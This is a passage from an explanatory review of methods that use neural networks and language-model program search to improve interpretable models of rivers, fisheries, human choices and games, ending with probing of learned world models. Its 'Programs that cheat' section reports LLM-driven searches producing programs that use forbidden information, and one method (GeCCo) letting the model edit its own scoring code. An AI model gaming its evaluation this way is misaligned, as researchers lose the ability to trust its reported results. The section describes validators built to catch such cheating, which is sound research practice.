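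On real British rivers, the predictions depended mostly on the networks, and the theory often added little or made prediction harder. In some cases, the network had disabled part of the theory by holding a parameter at a value where it had no effect. A modeller therefore has to check that steady parameters still have an effect before treating them as evidence for the theory. Parameters may also vary because the network is correcting bad rainfall data, so unsteadiness does not prove the theory wrong. A modeller can use the measurement to decide where to look, and plots of the parameters over time to help find the cause.

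Another remedy is to make the theory more detailed, so the network has less to correct. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues doubt that this would preserve much interpretability. A model with enough interacting buckets starts to resemble the network, whose memory cells also fill, drain and pass on their contents.

A stricter remedy is to stop the network from changing the parameters over time. It can still learn how the drainage rate depends on soil and slope, but each basin keeps one rate. Feng and colleagues tried both versions and found that daily changes improved the predictions only slightly. The equivalent in the fishery is to give the growth network only the stock as input. Adding the date and water temperature might improve its predictions, but the network could use them to compensate for a predator missing from the model. If the stock is the only input, that omission would cause errors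 that the growth curve cannot remove.

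## Using a black-box model to improve an interpretable one

A hybrid model still contains a network that people have to trust. Researchers can instead use a black box during development to find out what an interpretable model is missing, then leave it out of the finished model. The fishery manager, for example, could look for years in which the fifty-neuron network predicts the stock well and the logistic equation does not. If the stock was very low in all those years, the equation may need a term for the difficulty of finding mates when fish are scarce.

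### Scientific regret minimisation

When researchers try to improve a theory by studying its largest errors in a large dataset, many of those errors are due to chance. Suppose a survey asks a million questions, 100 people answer each one, and 25% of the population would say yes to every question. By chance alone, the share of yes answers will be more than 20 points too high on about four questions. A researcher who starts with the largest errors will look at these first and learn nothing from them.

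Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the theory with a network trained on the data, instead of with the data themselves. "Regret" refers to errors that a better theory could have avoided. Let $f(x)$ be the true average response to question $x$, $g(x)$ the theory's prediction, $\hat{f}(x)$ the network's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. At a given question, the expected squared gap between the theory and the data is

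$$(f - g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

and the squared gap between the theory and the network is

$$(\hat{f} - g)^2 = (f - g)^2 + 2(f - g)(\hat{f} - f) + (\hat{f} - f)^2$$

If the theory is off by 3 points and the noise is typically 10 points, the first expression is 109, of which only 9 comes from the theory's error. If the network is typically off by 2 points, in a direction unrelated to the theory's error, the second averages 13, of which 9 comes from the theory's error. The network is the better guide when the last two terms average less than $\sigma^2$. Nobody can check this directly, because $f$ is unknown. As a rule of thumb, Agrawal and colleagues trusted the network once it predicted better than the theory.

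They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid everyone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their theory adds up a value for each character in a group, then subtracts a penalty if the group is crossing illegally and another if the car must swerve to save it.

The theory's largest error against the raw data was on a dilemma in which a car would hit either four people in its path or a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99% of 649 participants let the car hit the people instead of the animals. The theory had predicted 12% and the network 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of participants made that choice, so the 99% figure was probably an error in the data.

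The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more useful. They involved a car heading for a person who was crossing illegally, with an animal crossing legally on the other side. In the worst case, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would let the car hit the person, the network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. In the theory, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours people over animals, and others for differences such as age and sex. After four rounds of changes, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The finished model is longer, and some of its rules apply only to combinations of three conditions, but a reader can still look up each rule's weight.

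Repeated changes like these can also fit chance patterns in the data, so the researchers registered predictions for three of their findings and then tested them on about 2,000 new participants. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. They also tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less when an adult was with them. Ten of the 12 statistical tests of this second finding matched the predictions.

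### The Centaur case study

Training the network for regret minimisation normally requires a large dataset from the experiment being studied. Centaur, the language model trained on 160 psychology experiments, might remove this requirement. Its developers tried it on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. The participants saw whether each of four experts approved of each of two products, then judged which product was better. When an expert approved of only one product, that product was better 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert.

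The developers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested a two-step rule: choose the product with more approvals, and if there is a tie, follow the best expert. They turned this rule into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. Lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far behind Centaur's 72.5.

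They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts approved of product A, while the second, third and fourth approved of B. The rule predicts B, by three approvals to two, but the participant chose A. In the other misses too, people chose the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. So people considered the best expert's opinion even when there was no tie. The developers replaced the two steps with a weighted average of "follow the majority" and "follow the best expert", and the score fell to 71.7. This is effectively a tie with Centaur, since the difference of 0.8 is less than the 2 points that the criterion adds for each parameter.

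The case study uses one small dataset, and the developers scored the new model on the same choices they had used to devise it. The Akaike criterion penalises extra parameters but not the search for a better rule. Centaur had also trained on other participants in the same experiment, so the case study does not show that it could guide research on an unfamiliar task. But the result changed the psychological conclusion. Among the original three strategies, the best explanation of people's choices was that they added up the approvals, giving more weight to better experts. The new model suggests that people combine two simpler rules instead.

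Binz, Rmus and colleagues (*Automated scientific minimization of regret*, 2025) call the usual way of finding such patterns the "method of staring". They automated it for the same experiment by giving a language model the theory's code and the choices that Centaur predicted better, then asking it to revise the theory. They repeated this five times in each of 30 runs. The average final score was 80.7 and the best was 71.7, although picking the best of 30 runs on the same data somewhat overstates the method's performance. Many of the revised theories gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the human researchers had done.

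### Searching for counterexamples

A theory may fit past experiments well because researchers happened to choose problems that suit it. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) looked for problems that do not suit the leading theory of how people play a game for the first time. In that theory, players assume that their opponent is equally likely to make any move, and choose the move with the highest average payoff. Fudenberg and Liang began with 86 games from earlier experiments, in which two players each choose one of three moves and their payoffs depend on both choices. The theory correctly predicted the most common first move in 72% of the games, and a decision tree did so in 77%.

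Fudenberg and Liang examined the nine games that the tree got right and the theory got wrong. In one, a move pays 40, 100 or 0, an average of 46.7, and another pays 45, 50 or 21, an average of 38.7. The theory predicts the first move, but 81% of players chose the second. People seemed willing to give up some average payoff to reduce risk. Fudenberg and Liang therefore raised each payoff to a power, which they estimated at 0.625, before averaging. The two moves are then worth 9.3 and 9.7, so the theory correctly predicts the safer one. With this one extra parameter, its accuracy rose to 79%.

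The new theory did even better on 200 games with random payoffs, where it was right 92% of the time. Because that left few failures to learn from, Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict how often people would follow the theory in a given game. They then generated more random games and kept 200 in which the predicted share was below half. On these games, the theory was right only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

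In one of the new games, both players earn 90 if they both choose the first move. The second move has a slightly higher average payoff, 57.3 against 55, but 72% of players chose the first. If both choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, and both earn more than in any other outcome where that is true. Economists call this a Pareto-dominant Nash equilibrium. A rule that predicts this equilibrium wherever it exists was right in 65% of the difficult games. Across all the games, the rule was right 56% of the time and the risk-averse theory 68%. A short decision tree that picks one of the two for each game was right 79% of the time.

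Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, look for small sets of choices that no version of a theory can fit. The classic example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utility of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be zero. Under expected utility, the two preferences require

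$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 \qquad\qquad 0.10\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1$$

The first inequality simplifies to $0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5$, which contradicts the second. So no utility function can explain both choices.

Maurice Allais found this example by intuition. Mullainathan and Rambachan replace the intuition with a network $\hat{f}$ trained to predict people's choices, and search for gambles $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that solve

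$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i), \hat{f}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of all versions of the theory, and $\ell$ measures the error. The inner step finds the version whose predictions are closest to the network's. The outer step changes the payoffs and probabilities a little at a time to increase even that version's error.

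They trained the network on the large set of gambles collected by Peterson and colleagues. The search found anomalies like Allais's and other kinds that do not appear in earlier research. A search for the largest disagreement can also find cases where the network is badly wrong, so the new anomalies needed testing on people. In a first experiment, new participants with money at stake violated expected utility on these gambles about as often as people do in the Allais paradox.

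### A missing pattern in a card game

Sometimes researchers cannot list everything a theory might be missing, because there are too many possibilities. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, studied a game in which two players each choose a king, 1, 2 or 3. One player wins if both choose kings or if they choose different numbers, and the other wins otherwise. Each player's best strategy is to be unpredictable, choosing the king 40% of the time and each number 20%. A round has 16 possible outcomes, so two rounds have 256 possible histories. Any group of these histories might affect the next choice, and there are $2^{256} - 1$ such groups.

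The data covered 2,589 pairs of players, who played 30 rounds each. The standard learning theory, in which players favour cards that have done well or would have done well, was only about 30% complete. A neural network with more than 5,000 parameters predicted much better, but its advantage became clear only with about ten times as much data as a typical laboratory experiment provides.

Hirasawa and colleagues looked for what the theory lacked by examining simpler algorithms trained on the same data, including a decision tree, rather than trying to read this network directly. As Liang describes the result, players treated the cards as two groups and were less likely to choose a card if they had recently played one from the same group. The researchers added this habit to the theory, along with the fact that the opponent has it too. The new version has about 100 parameters and predicts almost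 as well as the network. Although researchers needed unusually large amounts of data to find the pattern, the new version also clearly beats the old theory on datasets of ordinary size, where the network has no noticeable advantage.

The players were students taking an online course who played unsupervised and unpaid, probably with friends or relatives. Players with money at stake might try harder to avoid predictable habits.

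### Networks small enough to read

Another approach is to make the network small enough for people to interpret. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. The animals chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of leading to a reward changed without warning. Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices as well as larger networks did, and outperformed more than 30 versions of existing theories.

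Each unit carries one number from one choice to the next. A one-unit network has far more fitted parameters than a typical theory, but its entire memory of the past is a single number, so a person can plot everything it does. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to option 1. Its preference is

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 when the two options are equally likely and 2 when option 1 has a probability of 88%. The change in preference after a choice, $\Delta L$, depends only on the current preference, which option the animal chose and whether it got a reward. Plotting $\Delta L$ against $L$ therefore gives four curves, one for each combination of option and reward.

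Suppose a reward for option 1 always moves the preference 30% of the way towards 2, so that $\Delta L = 0.3\,(2 - L)$. The plot of $\Delta L$ against $L$ is then a straight line. A reward adds 1.2 to a preference of −2, adds 0.6 to a preference of 0, and leaves a preference of 2 unchanged. The steepness of the line is the learning rate, and the line crosses zero at the value where the preference would settle if the same result kept repeating.

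The standard theory of reward learning predicts that unrewarded choices move the preference towards indifference. A player who instead worked out which option was currently better would treat no reward from option 1 as equivalent to a reward from option 2, so the four curves, one for each combination of option and outcome, would merge into two. The network fitted to one monkey had four separate curves, and unrewarded choices moved its preference towards indifference, so the monkey seemed to learn from rewards in roughly the standard way. But the curves were bent, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was, an effect that none of the existing theories included.

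A network with two units needs a plot with arrows to show how both numbers change. After an unrewarded choice, the standard theory lowers the value of the chosen option towards zero. In a network fitted to one of the monkeys, the value moved towards that of the other option. If the chosen option was worth 0.3 and the other 0.7, an unrewarded choice would raise the value of the chosen one. When Li and colleagues added this effect to the standard theory, it predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network. They also fitted tiny networks to simulated players that followed known rules, and the best networks had the same number of variables as the rules. This makes it less likely that the patterns come from the fitting method.

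The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal to outperform the theories. To reduce that number, Li and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". They trained the teacher on all the animals, labelling each choice with the animal that made it. The student then learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for one animal. A probability of 80% gives the student more information than a single choice, and it also reflects what the teacher learned from other animals. For a representative mouse in the most complicated animal task, the student needed 350 choices to beat the best theory, compared with 3,000 for a network trained without a teacher.

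People usually make only 150 to 200 choices in such experiments, so the researchers used distillation for three human tasks as well. The best student networks had 5 to 20 units, partly because the tasks were more complex than the animals' tasks. A single number can describe a preference between two options, but preferences among four options need three numbers, and storing any other information takes more. One task also had rewards from 0 to 100, whereas the animals either received a reward or did not. Li and colleagues suggest that people also use richer strategies than the animals did.

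Nobody can plot a 20-unit network in the same way. For larger networks, Li and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how each preference changes with the current preferences and the latest result. They found, for example, that a reward for one option sometimes lowers the value of the others. A regression is easy to read, but it only approximates the network. They checked the effects by adding them to existing theories, and the theories' predictions improved.

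### Missed patterns and inherited errors

All of these methods require someone to recognise a pattern. In the games that Fudenberg and Liang designed to be difficult, the best decision tree was right 67% of the time but was too complicated to interpret. They got their idea from a tree limited to two questions, which was right 62% of the time, so they may have missed other patterns in the larger tree. Liang suggests that language models might take over this step, but warns that their training on existing research may limit them to existing ideas. Having a person turn each pattern into part of a theory also gives them a chance to reject misleading ones. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, point to networks that seemed to diagnose patients from medical images but had partly learned to recognise the hospital.

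The finished theory can also inherit the black box's errors. If the true answer is 10, and the theory and the network both predict 7, comparing them does not reveal the error. A network may also learn something that is true of the data but not of people in general. Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on online choices had probably learned from distracted participants. Regret minimisation would treat those choices as predictable behaviour missing from the theory, and a researcher might respond by adding random guessing to a theory of how people weigh risks. Distillation carries a similar risk because the student learns to copy the teacher's mistakes.

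Psychologists can catch many of these errors by running a new experiment, but a fishery manager usually cannot. If the manager changes the logistic equation to match the network's predictions at stock levels missing from the records, the equation could become less accurate while remaining just as easy to read.

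## World models written as programs by language models

In those studies, people had to turn each pattern found with a black box into part of a theory. A language model can instead write the theory as a short computer program that anyone can run and score against the data. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs and a computer to test them, for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Language models often make things up, but this does less harm if every suggestion is tested.

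### The search loop

This ten-line program predicts what a player will choose next in a game with several options and changing rewards:

```python
def next_choice(params, choice, reward, values):
    rate, fade, habit, focus = params
    values = [v * (1 - fade) for v in values]
    values[choice] += rate * (reward - values[choice])
    scores = [focus * v for v in values]
    scores[choice] += habit
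    weights = [exp(s) for s in scores]
    total = sum(weights)
    chances = [w / total for w in weights]
    return chances, values
```

The list `values` holds one number for each option. Line 3 fades every value slightly, line 4 moves the chosen option's value towards the latest reward, and line 6 adds a bonus for repeating the last choice. The remaining lines turn the scores into probabilities. Suppose two options have values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the player chooses the first and gets a reward of 1. With a rate of 0.5, a fade of 0.1, a habit of 0.4 and a focus of 3, the values become 0.68 and 0.54, and the program gives a 69% chance that the player will choose the first option again. Without a reward, the chance would be 34%.

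To score a program, a computer fits its parameters to half of a player's sessions and measures how well the program predicts the choices in the other half. The language model then receives one of the better programs, a few others with their scores, and an instruction to improve on them. It might replace line 4 with `values[choice] = reward`, so that the player values that option only by its latest reward. The predicted chance of a repeat rises from 69% to 86%. If real players behave more like this, the new program scores higher and is more likely to be the starting point for later changes.

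A search may repeat this cycle 100,000 times and find some programs that fit the data only by chance, so researchers need to test the best programs on players whose data the search never used.

### Reward learning in people and animals

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to model reward learning in people, rats and fruit flies. Their version, CogFunSearch, found programs that predicted choices better than the best hand-built model for each species. However, in an early report on the rat data, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a simple neural network significantly outperformed the programs. The search also relied partly on existing theory, since it found better programs when the prompt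 described the data and suggested the standard framework for reward learning.

A team with several of the same members closed most of the gap a year later. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a newer search tool, AlphaEvolve, in a method they call DataDIVER. The table gives differences in the typical probability that a model assigned to the actual choice, in percentage points:

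| Task | Best programs compared with hand-built model | Best programs compared with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | +0.5 | no clear difference |
| Rats, two-stage task | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Flies, two options | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys, three options | +0.5 | +1.0 |

On average, the programs and the networks were about equally accurate. On the monkey data, the network did worse than the hand-built model, probably for lack of data, which makes the programs look better by comparison. When the programs played the games by themselves, their choices depended on past rewards in much the same way as real choices did, while the hand-built models missed many of these patterns.

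But the most accurate programs were very hard to read. Kasenberg and colleagues measured this with Halstead effort, a rough estimate of how much work a programmer needs to understand a piece of code:

$$\text{effort} = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}\cdot(N_1+N_2)\,\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2)$$

Here $\eta_1$ is the number of different operations in the code and $N_1$ is how often they occur in total, while $\eta_2$ and $N_2$ are the same counts for variables and constants. Ignoring round brackets, line 4 of the ten-line program uses four different operations five times in total and four variables six times in total. Its effort is 99, compared with 12 for the replacement, `values[choice] = reward`. By this measure, DataDIVER's most accurate programs took about 13 times as much effort as the hand-built models.

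DataDIVER therefore runs a second search for the simplest program that keeps a set share of the gain over the hand-built model. The last column gives the researchers' impressions.

| Share of the gain kept | Effort, compared with the most accurate program | How readable |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| At least 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| At least 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
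| At least 50% | 10% | Easy to understand |

This is a fairly direct measurement of how much predictive accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. Choosing a program that is easy to understand loses as much as half of the improvement, or about 2.9 points in the human task. Only programs like those in the last two rows seem likely to pass the full audit that Dalrymple and colleagues require at level 3 of their safety ranking.

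The programs in the last row were simpler on average than the hand-built models, and nearly all of the simplified programs predicted better. So researchers had been giving up some accuracy without gaining any readability.

The programs also led to a discovery about people. In the programs for the four-option task, a new reward replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. If people learn this way, a high reward in the last round should make a player more likely to repeat the choice, but high rewards in earlier rounds should make the player more likely to switch, because they raised the value of the other options and the latest reward overwrote their effect on the chosen option. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it, although the hand-built model does not produce it. The hybrid model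 of Eckstein and colleagues also turned each reward directly into a value, but this agreement is not fully independent because Eckstein worked on both studies.

### Simplicity against fit in rock-paper-scissors

A search can also score simplicity and accuracy together from the start. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this with 129,087 choices by 411 people, who played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. AlphaEvolve began with a program that gives each move a probability of one third, as a perfectly rational player would. It then built up a frontier of programs that no other program could beat on simplicity or accuracy without doing worse on the other.

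Many programs on the frontier were almost equally accurate but differed widely in complexity, much like the Rashomon sets that Semenova and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best. For example, if the best program gave the actual moves a typical probability of 0.490, they would accept a simpler one at 0.486.

The most accurate program predicted people's moves about as well as a recurrent neural network and much better than an established theory of learning in games. Wang and colleagues also had four language models from 2025 play the same opponents. The programs predicted the moves of three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) better than the network did, perhaps because the network overfitted.

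The readable programs suggest why those three models beat the opponents more often than people did. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models keep separate counts for each possible previous move by the opponent, which takes nine, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses 27. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the nine counts show the pattern almost at once. The three counts come out equal and don't help predict the next move, so the program for people can learn to win only from its rewards.

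Wang and colleagues present these mechanisms as hypotheses that fit the data, and the human program describes average play, so an expert might keep track of more. But the result shows a risk in building a world model with language models in place of people, since in this game the simulated people would notice patterns faster than real ones.

### Programs that cheat

A search that rewards accuracy can also find programs that predict well by using information they should not have. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a method called DisCo that adds two safeguards. A validator rejects programs that use information a person would not have had. For example, it changes the data from later rounds and checks that the prediction for the current round stays the same. It also rejects programs that use the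 choice they are supposed to predict, or that give different answers to the same input. A cleaner then removes parameters that closely follow another parameter or barely differ between people.

The researchers compared DisCo with hand-built models on people whose data the search had not used. They scored the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for better models and, like the Akaike criterion, penalises extra parameters.

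| Task | Best hand-built model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

On the learning task, random guessing would score about 99. DisCo used a fairly small language model and tried only 200 programs per run, but it did better than the theory on every task. Starting the search from the theory helped a lot on the planning task but seemed to hurt on the other two. These comparisons do not show how close DisCo comes to matching a neural network.

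When Kwon and colleagues removed both the validator and the cleaner, the scores looked much better, but faulty programs were accepted. In one version of the planning task, the average score fell from 221 to 158 (lower is better), while 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent answers and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict. An earlier method, GeCCo, let the language model edit the scoring code too. Its final program failed the researchers' checks in two of five runs on each task, in some cases because of errors in calculating the score.

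Most of the validator's checks only run the program and compare its outputs, so they would work just as well on a black box. Readable code helps more with the next step, judging whether a valid program makes sense. In the hand-built model of the learning task, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad results, whereas in DisCo's program they differ in how quickly they forget the options they are not choosing. DisCo's program therefore predicts that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it, which an experiment could test.

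### Reproducing people's wrong answers

The programs so far describe how someone behaves over many rounds, but a program can also describe a single answer. Before language models could write code well, such programs worked mainly for simple rules. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* that the performance of program-based models of rule learning falls quickly as the programs become more complex.

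*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

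In behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines. They kept a changed program only if running it produced exactly that person's answer. After filtering out answers that looked like slips, they reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts. The successful programs were an average of 2.84 line edits from the correct rule. On some puzzles, the researchers also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, and reproduced only 25.8% of the errors.

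The other half remain unexplained. Some may come from rules that are further from the correct one, and others from carelessness that the filter missed. The 49% does not measure predictive accuracy, because the language model saw each answer before writing a program for it. A match also does not show how the person was thinking, because the search typically found two different programs for the same answer.

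On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct program, compared with 5% when the same procedure had to reproduce correct answers. About a fifth of the reproduced errors fit some of the examples but not all. People seem to settle for a simple rule that is good enough. Language models do this too, and the method reproduced between 51% and 63% of the errors made by the two models that LeGris and colleagues tested.

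### Formulas and programs for an agent's surroundings

An agent that plans its actions needs a model of its surroundings, and this can also take the form of a formula or program. Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model*, used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data without deciding on its form in advance. From recorded movements of a simulated pendulum, a transformer wrote this formula for its next position:

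$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\text{clip}\big(\omega_t + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta_t + 3\,\text{clip}(u_t, 2)),\; 8\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the pendulum's angle from upright, $\omega$ is its turning speed, $u$ is the motor's push, and $\text{clip}(x, c)$ keeps $x$ between $-c$ and $c$. The formula matches the simulator's rule exactly. A reader can tell from it that the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum horizontal, because gravity then contributes 15 and the motor at most 6.

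The transformer found the exact formula only after training on 5,000 recordings of the same pendulum. A version with general-purpose training produced formulas that did not resemble the true rule. Yet an agent that practised on simulations from those formulas learned to balance the pendulum from less experience than two standard methods needed. A formula can therefore be useful to an agent without describing how the system works. The exact formula was far better at predicting several steps ahead, but it did not help the agent learn faster, probably because the agent practised on simulations of only one or two steps.

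The pendulum is easy to model with a formula because nothing in it happens by chance and the researchers supplied the angle and speed directly. Their method cannot handle systems with many interacting parts, such as a humanoid robot, or improve a formula it has already written. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that ordinary symbolic regression does not directly apply when some of the variables are hidden.

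Programs can more easily include chance and hidden variables. The ten-line example returns probabilities and carries the player's unobserved values from one round to the next. A fishery program could do the same for a predator that nobody has counted. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward an automated science of the mind* that language models can search a much wider range of models but bring biases from their training data, while symbolic regression relies more on the data but can express less.

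Accuracy is a problem even where the rules are known, since most of the game models described earlier did not exactly match the real game. Scoring programs against recorded play could catch errors in common situations, but not in situations that never came up.

### Whether code is readable

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that logical, probabilistic and causal models are no easier to interpret than neural networks, although, like a page of code, they seem easier to understand than a list of network weights. In a textbook example, a diagram shows that the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of them can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because it has only five parts, which a person chose and gave familiar names. According to the discussion under the post,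 nobody could write a model by hand that did everything a large network does. A machine would have to generate most of the structure, and then a variable labelled "wet" might not track wetness at all.

One reply is that mislabelled variables are common in ordinary software too, and that a person's mistake is easier to correct than a label from an opaque process. Others in the same discussion think that a learned probabilistic model differs from a network only in degree, or that the post's title is overstated. Game engines and epidemic simulators also suggest that large programs can be readable in a useful sense. Perhaps no one understands the whole of an epidemic simulator, but engineers can find the part that handles infections and check it.

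Programs written by language models are machine-generated, but they use names and ideas that people already know. Evidence from DataDIVER suggests that this isn't enough to make long programs interpretable. Its most accurate programs had sensible variable names and plenty of comments, but the researchers still found them too complex to interpret. As Lipton argued, a model's size matters more for interpretability than its type.

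Familiar names can even mislead readers. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for the human task, the rule for updating the chosen option's value looked like the standard gradual one. They then had a computer delete or simplify each operation in turn and score the program again. Most of the rule turned out to be unnecessary, and overwriting the old value worked as well. In two runs without the validator, Kwon and colleagues found that a parameter called γ was higher in older people in one run and lower in the other, presumably because it had a different function in each program.

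DataDIVER's last step may make it harder to notice when a variable's name misdescribes what it measures. A second language model rewrites each program to make it more readable, and an automatic test confirms that the outputs have not changed. But the test does not check whether a variable called "novelty" measures novelty. Halstead effort does not reveal misleading names either, because it is based on the number of variables, not their names.

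Finally, more than one program may fit the data. Jagadish and colleagues warn that an automated search can produce different programs that cannot be told apart from behaviour alone, and suggest using brain recordings to choose between them. Another approach is to repeat the search and trust the ideas that recur. For example, all nine simplified programs for the monkeys made choices more random when the options had similar values. This is weaker evidence than nine independent discoveries would be, because the same language model wrote all nine programs and may tend to include that idea.

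The fishery manager has no equivalent of a brain recording. If the records contain no stock below 6, a program in which a stock below 2 collapses may fit them as well as one in which it recovers. The manager could give some weight to each program. Reading them would not show which is right, but it would show that they disagree only below 2, so a quota that keeps the stock well above that level would be safe under either.

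## Reading the inside of a learned world model

Researchers can leave an accurate neural network unchanged and try to work out how it makes its predictions, instead of replacing it with a program. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Most of the networks researchers study are far too large to plot unit by unit, so they need tools that pick out meaningful parts.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

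The board game Othello provided an early test. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and a move turns over some of the opponent's tiles. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far. The networks never received the rules or a picture of the board, but they predicted legal moves very reliably, according to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks kept track of the board.

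After each move, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a fact about the board from those numbers. For one square, researchers record $h$ at many points in many games, note whether black held the square, and fit

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

so that the score is positive when black held it. They then test the formula on other games. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, the fitted weights $w$ are 2 and −1, and $b$ is 0. An activity of (0.9, 0.3) gives a score of 1.5, so the probe's answer is black. The formula has to be simple, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, because a complicated probe could find almost anything. It might work out the board from the moves by itself.

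To use a probe, someone has to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for recurring patterns without labels. It rewrites the activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed pattern, or feature, and $z_k$ is its strength at that moment. Training makes the sum match $h$ as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the $z_k$ at zero. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. In an Othello network, one feature might be active whenever black holds a certain corner. Researchers prefer features to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

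*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that a probe may find information that the network never uses. Researchers test for this with an intervention, changing the network's activity and letting it continue. In the two-number example, subtracting 0.6 times the weights turns (0.9, 0.3) into (−0.3, 0.9) and the score from 1.5 into −1.5, which reverses the probe's answer. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, it was using that information. Li and colleagues made changes of this kind to their Othello networks, and the predicted moves switched accordingly.

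### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

Predicting legal moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 disks, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

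They found a less obvious case when they trained networks to give directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with the street lengths slightly altered, and one from random wandering. The first gave valid directions for 99% of new journeys, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from this network's activity 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

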